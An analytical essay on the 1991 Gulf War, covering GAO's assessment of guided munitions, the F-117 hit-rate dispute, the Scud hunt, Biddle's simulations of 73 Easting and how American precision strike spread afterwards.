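The 5% figure is equivalent to GAO's ratio of 1 guided munition to 19 unguided. It covers targets that planners had classed as strategic, which ranged from ministries and power stations to dug-in troops. It leaves out the A-10, an attack aircraft that fired about 4,800 guided missiles, because its strike records were too muddled to use. The often-quoted 8 or 9% is close to GAO's figure for the guided share by weight, which is higher because guided bombs tended to be heavier. According to *Air-Delivered Munitions in Desert Storm*, a compilation of official statistics, about half the guided bombs were 2,000-pound weapons or larger, compared with about 6% of the unguided ones.

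Cost was one reason for the low share. An ordinary bomb cost $649 on average and a laser-guided bomb more than $30,000, so guided munitions made up about 84% of the munitions bill. Some pilots had orders to save them for tanks, armoured carriers and artillery, and to drop ordinary bombs on everything else. Aircraft were another constraint. On the first day only 229 could both mark a target with a laser and drop a bomb on it, and two types, the F-117 and the F-111F, about 106 aircraft in all, delivered most of the guided-bomb tonnage. Cloud and smoke also limited the use of guided weapons, and many targets, such as ammunition depots, were large enough to hit with ordinary bombs.

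A small share of the munitions could still have destroyed many of the targets. Texas Instruments, which made the guidance kits, claimed that laser-guided bombs accounted for 5% of the ordnance and nearly half of the targets destroyed. GAO replied that nobody had compiled the data needed to work out how many targets any type of munition had destroyed.

### How GAO measured success

GAO's main contribution was to combine two sets of records. The first was a database of strikes compiled by the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a research project that the Air Force commissioned in August 1991. It listed which aircraft had attacked each of 862 strategic targets, when, and with what weapons. The second was a set of wartime damage reports by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) on 432 fixed targets. GAO could match 357 targets across the two sets.

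For each target GAO took the last damage report of the war. If DIA had concluded that the attacks had done their job and that no further strike was necessary, GAO rated the target "fully successful". Every other target was "not fully successful", including those with partial damage and those on which DIA had too little information to judge. By this test 190 of the 357 matched targets were successes, or 53%. The full set of 432 reports gives the same overall rate, with wide differences between types of target:

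| Type of target | Targets assessed | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| Known nuclear, biological and chemical sites | 21 | 76% |
| Surface-to-air missile sites | 26 | 69% |
| Bridges, roads and railways | 52 | 67% |
| Airfields and related sites | 37 | 65% |
| Command and communications | 128 | 57% |
| Electricity | 23 | 57% |
| Government centres | 25 | 52% |
| Oil | 24 | 38% |
| Military industry | 58 | 31% |
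| Naval | 14 | 29% |
| Fixed Scud missile sites | 24 | 25% |

Several of these groups are small, and DIA assessed only the targets that commanders asked about, so the percentages may not hold for the rest.

GAO then compared the tonnage dropped on each target and concluded that there was no consistent link between guided munitions and success. On average, the successes had received slightly more guided tonnage than the other targets (about 11 tons against 9) and less unguided tonnage (about 44 tons against 54). But in four categories (electricity, naval, missile sites, and nuclear, biological and chemical sites), the targets that fell short had received more guided tonnage than the successes.

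A comparison of this kind could find no link even if guidance made a great difference to each bomb, because tonnage partly reflects how hard a target was to destroy. If one bunker collapses under the first bomb and another survives three attacks, the second will have received more bombs and may still count as a failure. GAO says that repeat attacks may explain why the less successfully attacked targets received more tonnage overall. Planners also chose guided bombs for small, hardened targets.

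A "target" in these records is an installation, and an airfield with many separate shelters can count as one, so the overall average of 55 tons per target does not mean that a single building typically needed that much. Successful attacks on airfields used an average of 44 tons of guided munitions and 153 tons of unguided ones, while those on missile sites averaged less than one ton of guided munitions and about seven tons of unguided ones.

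### How often guided bombs hit

The largest claims were about the F-117, a stealth aircraft, which is hard to detect by radar. The Pentagon reported that 80% of the bombs dropped by F-117s hit their targets. GAO checked the F-117 unit's own database and found that about a third of the reported hits either lacked supporting video or conflicted with other entries. One entry recorded a hit alongside a remark that the bomb had struck the wrong bunker. GAO put the hit rate between 55% and 80%, with the lower figure assuming that every doubtful hit was a miss.

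A quarter of the scheduled F-117 strikes also ended without a bomb being released, mostly because of bad weather. Multiplying the 75% chance of release by the 55–80% chance of a hit gives 41–60%, the range GAO placed first among its findings. That range is the right one for deciding how many aircraft to send, but the share of dropped bombs that hit is the better measure of whether the guidance worked. The Pentagon's 80% is a share of dropped bombs, so it is comparable to the 55–80% range, although it is often compared with the lower one.

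The true rate was probably well above 55%. Of the 535 doubtful hits, 360 were doubtful because the database gave a distance between the bomb and its aim-point. The largest distance was 540 feet, clearly a miss, but half were about 16 feet (5 metres) or less. That is close enough for many targets, though not for a hardened shelter. Counting that half as hits would raise the lower limit by up to nine percentage points.

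GAO's findings contradicted Texas Instruments' slogan "one target, one bomb." GAO examined 20 aim-points, including bridges, bunkers and aircraft shelters, that crews had attacked with the most advanced laser-guided bombs. Each had received at least two bombs, the average was four, and one had received ten. The slogan was never realistic for such targets, since the hit formula also gives four bombs for a hardened shelter and a CEP of 10 feet.

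Some of the extra bombs were wasted because of failures in the last step of the kill chain, checking the damage from earlier strikes. At Tallil airfield in southern Iraq, at least seven laser-guided bombs hit one bunker. Video from the aircraft showed that the third and fourth had already done the required damage, but the people ordering the strikes either did not have that information or did not understand it, and they sent two more attacks. GAO's tonnage figures do not distinguish this kind of failure from a failure of the bombs themselves.

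### Bridges and cruise missiles

GAO usually could not tell which weapon had damaged a target, because several kinds of aircraft had attacked it before anyone assessed the damage. Data on bridges are better evidence about guidance than GAO's tonnage comparison, because guided and unguided bombs were aimed at the same kind of target. *Desert Storm Firsts*, a fact sheet from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research centre that works for the US Navy, gives a hit rate against bridges of 60% for laser-guided bombs and below 1 in 14 for unguided bombs. Guidance therefore made a hit more than eight times as likely. GAO cautions, however, that CNA could separate the effects of the two kinds of bomb for only a few bridges.

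Counting only the price of the bombs, guided weapons were no cheaper per hit on a bridge than unguided ones. A 2,000-pound laser-guided bomb cost $22,000 and an ordinary bomb of that size cost $1,871, so CNA's hit rates imply about $37,000 in guided bombs per hit and at least $26,000 in unguided ones. But an attacker would need more than 14 unguided bombs for each hit, compared with fewer than two guided ones, and the additional flights cost money and expose more crews to enemy fire.

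Hitting bridges also fell short of the purpose of the attacks, which was to starve the Iraqi army in Kuwait of supplies. GAO reported that the bombing cut the capacity of the highways from Baghdad towards Kuwait from about 200,000 tonnes a day to roughly a tenth of that, and cut the only railway completely. But the army had such large stocks on hand that the Air Power Survey judged it weakened but not "strangled" when the ground war began. Air strikes also shut down more than 90% of Iraq's refining capacity, by a CIA estimate, but Iraqi units already had fuel for weeks or months.

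Tomahawk cruise missiles were first used in combat in this war, and their hit rate fell as it went on. According to CNA, 80% and 90% of the missiles in the first two sorties hit their targets. In the third, fewer than half reached them, apparently because the Iraqis had begun shooting them down. GAO, drawing on a joint study by CNA and DIA, reports that over the whole war about as many missiles failed to arrive as hit their targets.

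Tomahawks also had problems that Iraq did not cause. Flat desert had few features for their terrain-matching system to match. Two hit the air defence headquarters in Baghdad but made only small craters in its roof of 11-foot-thick reinforced concrete. On 1 February the Navy fired six at an airfield near Baghdad in daylight, and only two arrived. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, approved no more launches after that day. The Survey said this may have been because Washington disliked the television pictures of daylight strikes on Baghdad, or because the missiles were too expensive for the size of their warheads.

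### The argument with the Air Force

GAO published a short summary of its findings in July 1996, a year before the detailed version. *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gave the reply of the Air Force Association, which supports the service. Its best point came from Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, who objected that GAO had weighted every strike between two damage reports equally, whether it came early, against strong defences, or late, when the defences were weak. The magazine added that planners had assigned guided weapons to the most difficult and critical targets. Both objections are sound and weaken any ranking of weapons based on GAO's tonnage figures.

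The magazine also reported that each destroyed target took 2.2 guided munitions, about half the average in GAO's sample of 20 aim-points, but did not explain how it reached the figure. It compared this with 9,000 bombs per target in the Second World War and 176 in Vietnam. A former Secretary of the Air Force, whom GAO quotes, gave figures of 300 for Vietnam and one for the Gulf. These comparisons are too loose to support a precise ratio, but even GAO's average of about four is a tiny fraction of any of the older figures. GAO agreed that destroying point targets took clearly fewer laser-guided bombs than unguided ones, in this war and earlier ones.

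Elsewhere the magazine went beyond the evidence, saying that air power had destroyed Iraq's command-and-control system by dawn on the first day. Lockheed, the maker of the F-117, claimed that its aircraft had hit 37 important targets that night and brought down the air defence system. The F-117 unit's records show hits on 21 of the 37. DIA assessed 11 of the air defence targets that F-117s had been sent against and found that eight needed another attack. Air Force intelligence described the system as "down but not out" on the fifth day, and Saddam Hussein could still direct many of his forces at the end of the war.

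The Gulf War Air Power Survey judged the air campaign more favourably than GAO did, but more cautiously than the magazine. Its *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993) calls the war one of the most operationally successful in history, with air operations playing the leading part, but says that much about the bombing's effect on Iraq's army and government remains unclear. The survey's researchers had no access to Iraqi records. Its *Weapons, Tactics, and Training and Space Operations* (1993) says superior technology gave the coalition a "decided advantage".

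The Survey was promised independence, and its director, Eliot Cohen, was an academic, but it had ties to the circle that had been thinking about a revolution in warfare. Barry Watts led its work on operations and effects. Andrew Marshall sat on its review committee, as did Jasper Welch, whose views on targeting information Watts later cited. Watts, Marshall and the Survey should therefore not count as three independent sources when they agree about 1991.

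The Survey and GAO disagree less about Iraq's air defences than one might expect. Iraq shot down or damaged an average of 6.2 coalition aircraft a day in the first five days and about 1.5 a day afterwards. GAO estimates from a chart in the Survey that Iraq fired about 151 surface-to-air missiles in the last eight days of the air war, and that only two shot down or damaged an aircraft. Iraqi crews had largely stopped using radar to guide the missiles. Suppressing these defences was a major success, and guided weapons contributed to it, including some 2,000 missiles that home on radar signals. But the coalition had also ordered most of its aircraft to stay high, which by itself lowered losses. Guns and small heat-seeking missiles remained dangerous at low altitude until the end.

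Guided bombs were well suited to attacking hardened aircraft shelters, because a near miss does little damage to thick concrete. Airfields, including their shelters, received a greater tonnage of guided weapons than any other type of strategic target. Iraq's air force stopped fighting within days. Its pilots flew to Iran, hid their aircraft in shelters, or parked them among civilians. Of 724 fixed-wing aircraft, the coalition destroyed about 290, another 121 escaped to Iran, and 313 were still intact in Iraq when the war ended. The Survey stated that the Iraqi air force had not been completely destroyed, which GAO considered an understatement because most of the aircraft had survived. Coalition pilots cared mainly that Iraqi fighters had stopped challenging them, and by that standard the campaign succeeded quickly, but the 313 aircraft left in Iraq gave its neighbours reason for concern.

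The Survey also stopped short of declaring a revolution. Bloomgarden and Conetta (1994) report that Cohen thought the war strongly suggested a fundamental change was possible if investment continued and organisations and methods changed too. He concluded that "if a revolution is to occur, someone must make it".

### Targets that nobody could find

The campaign's clearest failures were in finding targets and had little to do with accuracy. Iraq fired Soviet-designed Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers, and the coalition diverted large numbers of aircraft to hunt the launchers. Conditions were nearly ideal, since the coalition controlled the air, nobody jammed its sensors, and each launch lit up the night sky. Controllers directed F-15s to the site of a Scud launch that had just occurred 42 times, but the crews released weapons on only eight of those occasions.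 GAO found no confirmed destruction of a mobile launcher in the entire war, and the Survey and the Pentagon reached the same conclusion.

They did credit the hunt with keeping launches down. Iraq fired about five Scuds a day in the first ten days, then about one a day, and then three a day in the last week. GAO was sceptical because the number of launches on a given day was not consistently related to the number of aircraft hunting that day. That is a weak test, since a crew might hide for a week because of the general danger, however many aircraft were overhead on a given night. The late rise is a better reason for doubt, because it suggests that Iraq could still launch when it wanted to.

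More accurate bombs would have made almost no difference to the Scud hunt, because the coalition struggled to find launchers and get weapons to them before they drove away.

The coalition failed to destroy Iraq's nuclear programme because planners did not know about most of its facilities. GAO's success rate for nuclear, biological and chemical targets, 76%, is the highest of any category, but it covers only sites that planners knew about, so it is a poor measure of overall damage to Iraq's weapons programmes. The coalition did serious or moderate damage to three nuclear facilities, fewer than 15% of those that United Nations inspectors identified after the war, and GAO describes the programme as virtually intact. Iraq also admitted later that it still had 150,000 chemical munitions.

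Tanks were easier to find, because many sat in the open desert in recognisable formations for nearly six weeks. Even so, pilots at high altitude often could not tell a tank from a truck, or see whether an earlier attack had wrecked it. A CIA study of 12 Iraqi divisions estimated that aircraft had destroyed 43% of their 2,665 tanks before the ground war. The method favoured a high estimate, because it counted every tank that had not moved as destroyed, including any that had broken down or been abandoned. Losses ranged from 13% to 30% in three armoured and mechanised divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, which were farther from the front and faced fewer attacks.

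### Why 1991 was an easy test

The coalition had nearly six months to prepare, with good bases nearby in Saudi Arabia and the Gulf states, and Iraq did nothing to interrupt the build-up. American crews practised over the desert, and planners studied Iraq's air defences by setting off its radars to see how the operators reacted. The defences were weaker than they looked. Iraq had designed them for limited attacks from Israel or Iran, and hitting a few key points disrupted much of the rest of the system.

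Iraq also made little effort to interfere with the coalition's targeting. It used some decoys and camouflage, but it did little or no jamming of aircraft radars, and GAO found no jamming of satellite communications. The most effective obstruction was smoke from the hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells that Iraqi troops set on fire late in the war. The smoke blocked lasers and infrared sensors, though this was probably unintended, since the troops apparently set the fires to punish Kuwait.

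Weather was the one condition that went against the coalition, and it seriously limited the guided weapons. The region had its worst winter weather in 14 years, with cloud covering more than half the sky on 21 of the war's 43 days. Bad weather alone stopped 18% of scheduled F-117 strikes. Other likely battlefields are much cloudier. The cloud base is normally at or below 3,000 feet only 9% of the time over Baghdad, compared with 33% at Osan in South Korea and 64% at St Petersburg. In a war in either place, cloud would have made the laser-guided bombs of 1991 unusable for a good part of the time.

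Commanders were confident of victory and put the survival of crews first, so after losses in the opening days they kept most aircraft above 12,000 to 15,000 feet. Pilots had trained to bomb from low altitude. From high up, wind pushed unguided bombs off course, and one group of pilots recalled that even an aircraft hangar looked "tiny" from seven miles away. Guided bombs lost some accuracy too, but much less. The gap between guided and unguided bombs in 1991, including in CNA's figures for bridges, is probably wider than it would have been if pilots had bombed from the heights they had trained for. But flying lower would have exposed them to the guns and heat-seeking missiles that did most of the damage to coalition aircraft. With a guided bomb, a crew could stay above most of that fire and still have a good chance of hitting a bridge.

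## How much of the 1991 victory came from technology

Few experts doubted that the coalition would win the Gulf War, but almost none expected it to lose so few people. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), Stephen Biddle counts 240 dead among 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its one-sided victory in the 1967 Six-Day War was more than ten times as high, and Germany's in Poland and France in 1939–40 was more than twenty times as high.

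According to the Dupuy Institute, which studies models of combat, medical staff at the American headquarters reportedly told the Secretary of Defense in December 1990 to expect 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed. 148 Americans died. By Biddle's count, the best published forecast was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high. In *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's later book, Owens (2006) says the best forecast was off by a factor of two, a minor difference given how far off most forecasts were.

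This surprise did much to create the belief in a revolution. Malkasian writes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that the war convinced many people that the United States was going through a revolution in military affairs. Replying to his critics in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) pointed out that if the coalition had only matched Israel's loss rate, it would have repeated a 24-year-old result, and there would have been little reason to call it revolutionary.

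### Better weapons or a weak enemy

Iraq had 26 divisions of conscript infantry near the Saudi border, with better-equipped armoured divisions and the Republican Guard behind them. When the ground offensive began on 24 February, two US Marine divisions attacked near the coast while the main force swung around the western end of the Iraqi line, a manoeuvre later known as the left hook. The conscripts surrendered in large numbers. But from 26 February VII Corps, the strongest American armoured force, met Guard and army divisions that fought to keep a line of retreat open. VII Corps destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks during the ground war. It lost 47 soldiers and no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

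Most early accounts credited technology. One of the first and most influential, according to Biddle's survey of the literature, came from William Perry, who had started Assault Breaker. In this view, stealth, new sensors, guided weapons and the suppression of Iraq's air defences let aircraft wreck the Iraqi army's equipment and morale before coalition troops had to fight it at close quarters. Grant (1991), a military analyst writing within days of the ceasefire, thought guided weapons had devastated Iraq's ability to conduct operations and paved the way for the ground battle, though he also credited skilful strategy. Eliot Cohen, who directed the Gulf War Air Power Survey, judged in *The Mystique of U.S. Air Power* (1994) that air power had made the final assault about as effortless as war allows. According to *A League of Airmen*, some went further and argued that aircraft could have won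 alone with more time.

Another version of the argument concerns weapons on the ground. The American M1A1 tank had thermal sights, which detect a vehicle's heat through darkness and dust. It also had stronger armour and a gun that fired dense depleted-uranium rounds. On this account, American crews could hit Iraqi tanks from distances at which the Iraqis could not effectively fire back.

Sceptics answered that Iraq had hardly fought. The political scientist John Mueller wrote, "The Americans gave a war and no one showed up." The Survey also put Iraq's army at 200,000 to 220,000 troops just before the ground war, far below the American wartime estimate of 547,000. Rochlin and Demchak report early critics who thought that, after the first days of air combat, the war looked more like a structured training exercise, which would make it a poor test of either side's weapons.

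### Why Biddle rejects both explanations

Biddle objects to the air-power explanation because too many Iraqi tanks survived. He calculates from the Survey's data that Iraq lost about 48% of its tanks in the theatre during the bombing, which left about 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Measure of Airpower* (1998) claims that two-thirds of the armour was gone before the ground war. The CIA's estimate of 43% for 12 divisions is much closer to Biddle's figure. The Republican Guard, which had the strongest will to fight, had lost less than 24% of its tanks.

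Many of the surviving crews did fight. On 26 February, in a sandstorm, part of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment met a brigade of the Guard's Tawakalna division near a map line called 73 Easting. One American troop, with 9 M1 tanks and 12 Bradleys (lighter armoured vehicles), hit 37 Iraqi T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The brigade eventually lost 113 armoured vehicles, while Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American. American crews heard small-arms fire hitting their vehicles, some Iraqi infantry hid until the attackers had passed and then fired rockets at them from behind, and the Iraqis counterattacked after dark.

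Biddle cannot say how many Iraqi crews fought across the whole theatre, so he gives a range, from 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles to nearly everything that survived the bombing. In 1967 Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli ones. At that rate, the coalition would have lost about 160 armoured vehicles on the low figure and about 550 on the high one. It actually lost about 40, so by this crude measure the expected losses were between four and fourteen times the actual losses. Biddle's case against the older explanations is weaker at the low end, because several ordinary advantages added together could plausibly explain a fourfold gap, but a fourteenfold gap is much harder to explain that way.

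The M1A1's technology isn't a complete explanation either, because the Marines did as well largely without it. Most of their tanks were M60A1s, a 1960s design without thermal sights or the newer gun and armour, but the Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army did, both in number and as a share of their strength. However, they had the same control of the air, and an Army brigade with M1A1s was attached to them. The comparison is therefore evidence against the best tanks being necessary, but not much evidence about the importance of air power.

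Biddle adds that American units with M1A1s usually lost at the Army's National Training Center in California, where they fought hundreds of mock battles against a resident force that simulated an enemy with T-72s. That force was extremely skilled and knew the ground well, so the exercises are a poor forecast of an ordinary war. But they support Biddle's narrower point that a better tank does not guarantee a victory with few losses.

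Strategy and numbers do not explain the rest of the victory either. The left hook avoided much of the border defences, but VII Corps still attacked the Guard head-on, from the direction it expected. At Medina Ridge an American brigade attacked an Iraqi brigade of roughly equal size in prepared positions and destroyed it without losing anyone. At 73 Easting the attackers were outnumbered.

The last possible explanation is Iraqi incompetence. Biddle accepts that the Iraqis were very poor soldiers, but doubts they were much worse than other badly beaten armies that inflicted far heavier losses, such as the Arab armies of 1967 or the Italians in North Africa in 1941. This is the weakest step in his argument because, as he admits, nobody has a good way to measure differences in skill between armies. His claim that earlier gaps were about as large as the one in 1991 therefore rests on judgement.

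### How technology punished mistakes

Biddle himself explains the low losses by an interaction of three causes. New weapons made defensive mistakes far more damaging, Iraq made many mistakes, and American troops were good enough to exploit them. He thinks losses would not have been so low without all three.

The M1A1's technical advantages were real, but how much they helped depended on how the Iraqis had prepared their positions. Western crews dig a tank into the ground and hide the soil. The Republican Guard piled loose sand around its vehicles on the surface, which marked each position from thousands of metres away on a flat plain. The sand gave almost no protection, and American crews saw their rounds go through it, through the vehicle behind it and out the other side. The same gun could not penetrate enough solid earth to reach a properly dug-in tank, and a thermal sight could not find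 one hidden below ground level.

Poor warning did comparable damage. Armies place observers in front of their main positions to report an approaching enemy, and a one-word radio message is enough. At 73 Easting the observers apparently sent nothing before the Americans destroyed them. Weeks of bombing made the lack of warning more harmful, because Iraqi crews had learned that aircraft targeted vehicles and so spent less time in them. When American tanks opened fire, many crews mistook this for another air raid and ran to their shelters. In one American troop's sector, about 18 minutes passed between first contact with the main Iraqi line and the first observed return fire.

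This indirect effect helps explain the Marines' success. A 1960s tank can easily destroy an unoccupied modern one, and the Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on its front were empty. But some of the crews had deserted, so it is uncertain how many vehicles were empty because of poor warning. Air power could also have mattered a great deal here without destroying many tanks, so counting wrecks could understate its effect.

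The last factor was American skill. The regiment kept a tight formation through a long approach march in a sandstorm, and 85% of its 215 recorded shots hit. Biddle concludes that technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but makes much less difference when both sides are skilled.

### Refighting the battle on a computer

To test this idea, Biddle used simulations of 73 Easting. The Institute for Defense Analyses, where he worked, had reconstructed the battle with DARPA and the Army. Their researchers surveyed the battlefield soon after the fighting, interviewed participants, and replayed the reconstruction for them to resolve contradictions in the record. The Institute used Janus for experiments, an Army combat model that follows individual weapons and includes chance. *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992) describes that work.

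The experiments varied the quality of the Iraqi positions, whether the Iraqis had warning, whether the Americans had thermal sights, whether they controlled the air, and whether their formation stayed concentrated or became strung out on the march.

| Run | Iraqi positions | Warning | Thermal sights | Command of the air | US formation | US vehicles lost (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical case | Poor | No | Yes | Yes | Concentrated | 2 |
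| A | Good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Concentrated | almost 50 |
| B | Good | No | Yes | Yes | Concentrated | 5 |
| C | Poor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Concentrated | about 2 |
| D | Poor | Yes | No | Yes | Concentrated | 39 |
| E | Poor | No | No | Yes | Concentrated | 16 |
| F | Poor | No | No | No | Concentrated | 40 |
| G | Poor | No | Yes | Yes | Strung out | more than 25 |

Correcting only one Iraqi mistake hardly helped. Better positions alone raised American losses from two vehicles to five, and better warning alone left them at about two. Correcting both mistakes raised American losses to almost 50 vehicles, compared with about five if the separate effects had added together or even multiplied, and cut Iraqi losses from 86 vehicles to about 30. Iraqi tanks then stayed hidden until their commanders saw a target, so thermal sights could not detect them at long range, and every crew was at its weapons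 when the Americans came close enough to be seen.

In Biddle's account, command of the air helped at 73 Easting mainly by keeping Iraqi crews out of their vehicles, so a timely warning should cancel most of that benefit. Runs D and F, in which the Americans had no thermal sights, fit this prediction. The Americans lost 39 vehicles when the Iraqis had warning and 40 when the Iraqis had no warning but the Americans had no command of the air.

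A simulation can change one condition and hold the others fixed, which is impossible with a real battle. But its results depend on the rules built into it. The historical run lost two vehicles and the real regiment lost one to Iraqi fire. The similar losses are some evidence that this run was realistic, but they do little to confirm the other seven. In comparisons with field tests and training exercises, versions of Janus produced tank engagements at longer ranges than the real ones and made some anti-tank missiles much too deadly.

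As Biddle notes in a footnote, Janus gives every crew American-level skill unless someone programs in a mistake, so the simulated Iraqis already shot, coordinated and maintained their vehicles far better than the real ones. With both mistakes removed in Run A, the defenders were in effect a first-rate army with Iraqi equipment. The run therefore does not show that the actual Guard could have stopped the regiment by digging in and answering its radios.

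The result also depends on how well the model assumes the Iraqi tanks were dug in. Biddle assumed ramped positions in which a tank could hide completely and then move up to fire. The Army's simulations assumed shallower positions that always left the turret exposed, and their results were much closer to the small rise in runs B and C. Biddle reasonably regards the Army's version as only a partial improvement in Iraqi skill, but the most dramatic number in the table still depends on one demanding standard of digging. The runs also kept the Americans on the routes they actually took, although a commander who had lost twenty vehicles might have stopped and called for artillery or aircraft.

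For these reasons, the pattern across runs is more credible than any single loss figure. Thermal sights need a visible target, and better data would probably not change that. It is much less certain whether 20 vehicles or 50 would have been lost against a skilled defence.

### Press, Mahnken and Watts reply

In 1997 the political scientist Daryl Press argued that either American skill or American technology alone would have been enough to beat Iraq. As evidence for skill, he cited the fighting at the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment defeated an Iraqi counterattack without loss. For technology, he cited Wadi al Batin, where Iraqi T-72s fired at M1A1s from close range but, on Press's reading, could not penetrate their armour.

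Biddle replied that Burqan was a poor test because most American units attacked prepared positions, whereas the Marines there were repelling an attack, which defenders have often done with few losses using old weapons. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored between four and eleven hits, yet Iraqi fire still destroyed four M1A1s by hitting their thinner side or rear armour. A skilled defender tries to get such shots. In the Second World War, 70% of the hits by German gunfire on American Sherman tanks were on the side or rear. The Iraqis at Wadi al Batin shot badly and coordinated poorly, so the battle cannot be used to judge how M1A1s would have done against a skilled enemy.

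Both answers are good, but they partly address different questions. Biddle wanted to explain why losses were so low, and Press wanted to explain why the victory was so lopsided. Biddle insists that only his question matters for policy. Press's question also matters for judging whether an advantage is decisive, because a country that wins easily but at Israel's 1967 loss rate has still won. If American skill alone would have produced that kind of victory in 1991, technology greatly reduced losses but didn't decide who won.

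Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle had based too much of his argument on one small battle and had neglected air power. Their earlier work differed in its emphasis on technology. Mahnken's *War in the Information Age* (1995) predicted that information technology would eventually transform the nature of war, whereas Watts's *Doctrine, Technology, and War* (1996) was concerned with the limits on how much war could change. Together they explained the 1991 result by "situation awareness", meaning how well each side understood what was happening around it, and by friction, the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the accidents and confusion that make simple things difficult in war. They wrote that air power had "blinded, bloodied, pinned down, and frustrated" the Iraqi army, and that the units still able to fight were irrelevant to the outcome.

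Biddle answered that the supposedly blind and pinned-down Iraqi army had moved about five divisions into the path of VII Corps after the ground war began. The Iraqis had also surprised the coalition at Burqan and, earlier, at the Saudi town of Khafji, but lost both battles, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that credits victory to awareness. He denied neglecting air power and noted that his theory gave it a large indirect role. He answered the criticism about 73 Easting by pointing out that most of his article concerned other evidence, and that VII Corps' other battles against the same blocking force had gone much the same way.

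A third critic, Thomas Keaney, shared Mahnken and Watts's view that bombing had caused much of the Iraqis' ineptitude. Biddle replied that Iraq had fought almost as badly in its long war with Iran in the 1980s, when it faced no serious air threat. This is probably his best point in the exchange. Bombing can keep a crew out of its tank, but it does not explain why army engineers build the wrong kind of position. Biddle also complained that Mahnken and Watts had not said what evidence would count against their theory. This is fair, though his own theory would be easier to test with an independent measure of skill.

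Press returned to the subject in 2001 and argued that the bombing had not seriously weakened the Iraqi army's ability to fight. *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a blog post on the article, lists the five effects he thought the air campaign had failed to achieve: critical damage to manoeuvre, to command and communications, to supply, and to morale, and critical losses of equipment. The post objects that losing 40% of its armour must have hurt an army that was already outclassed, and that the front-line troops, who had taken the worst of the bombing, surrendered or fled in large numbers. The disagreement depends partly on which Iraqi troops are meant. The conscripts were bombed harder than the Republican Guard and collapsed, but nobody knows how well they would have fought without the bombing, and Biddle suspects they may never have had the will to fight.

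### Dividing the credit

If Biddle is even roughly right, no one can calculate technology's share of the victory. In his simulations, the Americans lose 38 more vehicles than in the historical case if they have no thermal sights or command of the air, and about 48 more if the two Iraqi mistakes are corrected instead. Together, the two effects come to about 86 vehicles, more than the 68 the Americans had. People can therefore cite the same simulations, without miscounting, to credit either technology or Iraqi mistakes with most of the result.

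Precision strike's share of the credit is even harder to determine, because much of the technology in this dispute was not guided munitions. The tank rounds at 73 Easting were unguided, and crews hit their targets with good sights, stable guns and practice. Guided weapons helped by suppressing air defences and by making Iraqi crews afraid to stay in their vehicles. Narrow technologies were necessary for such low coalition losses, but no single one produced them.

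The coalition may not even have needed a technical lead. In his reply to Press, Biddle suspected that the result would have been quite similar if Iraq had had American equipment and used it no better than it used its own. On this view, the outcome depended on how lethal the available weapons had become and which army could use and survive them. Biddle did not test this, and an Iraqi army with thermal sights and M1A1s would surely have scored occasional hits. But if he is right, keeping a technology from rivals protects less of the advantage than one might think, at least against rivals who would use it badly.

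In his book *Military Power*, Biddle later extended the argument to modern warfare in general. Its central idea is force employment, meaning how well an army uses what it has through tactics, training and coordination. As Owens explains, Biddle thinks armies have survived increasingly deadly weapons since 1918 by dispersing, hiding, suppressing enemy fire and letting small units act on their own. Many states find this hard to copy, partly because autocrats may not trust junior officers with so much freedom. Owens is sympathetic but points out that Germany's army fought better than its opponents in both world wars, and Germany still lost both because its enemies had more resources and its own strategy was bad. So even a large advantage in battle, whatever its source, may not decide a war.

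A sensor that reliably warned of an approaching enemy is one narrow system a weaker side could buy to try to catch up, and it would have corrected one of the two Iraqi mistakes. In the simulations, this warning would have achieved almost nothing against attackers with every American advantage (run C). Against attackers without thermal sights, it would have raised American losses from 16 vehicles to 39.

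## How long the American advantage lasted, and why

Long-range precision strike was still close to an American monopoly in 2013, according to *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013). Twenty years earlier, Andrew Marshall had thought it might become the dominant way of fighting. Many American analysts had expected the major powers to copy it quickly, because other countries could study Iraq's defeat closely and much of the technology behind that defeat was at least twenty years old.

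### From mostly unguided to mostly guided

American forces came to use mostly guided weapons over the twelve years after the Gulf War. The table is based on Watts's counts of the guided weapons they used in four air campaigns.

| Campaign | Days | Guided weapons | Average per day | Result when the main fighting ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 43 | 17,162 | 399 | Iraq left Kuwait |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 78 | 6,708 | 86 | Serbian forces left Kosovo |
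| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 176 | 12,001 | 68 | The Taliban lost power |
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | 17,799 | 593 | Saddam Hussein's government fell |

According to Watts, guided weapons made up less than 8% of air munitions in 1991 and more than 60% in 2003. Yet American forces used only slightly more guided weapons in 2003 than in 1991. The share rose because they dropped fewer than 10,000 unguided bombs, compared with more than 210,000 in 1991.

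Sources disagree on what share of the munitions used in 1999 was guided. *Sustaining America's Precision Strike Advantage* (Gunzinger and Clark, 2015) gives 60.6%, but its total of 5,924 munitions of all kinds is smaller than Watts's count of guided weapons alone. The 60.6% figure probably covers only part of the campaign, so guided weapons may have become the majority later than it suggests.

In 1999 the satellite-guided JDAM was scarce, and only the B-2 could carry it. By 2001, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, almost every American combat aircraft could. The targeting network improved too. Watts reports that 20% of sorties in 1991 received their targets, or a change of target, after take-off. In early data for 2003, more than 90% of sorties received updated target information in flight.

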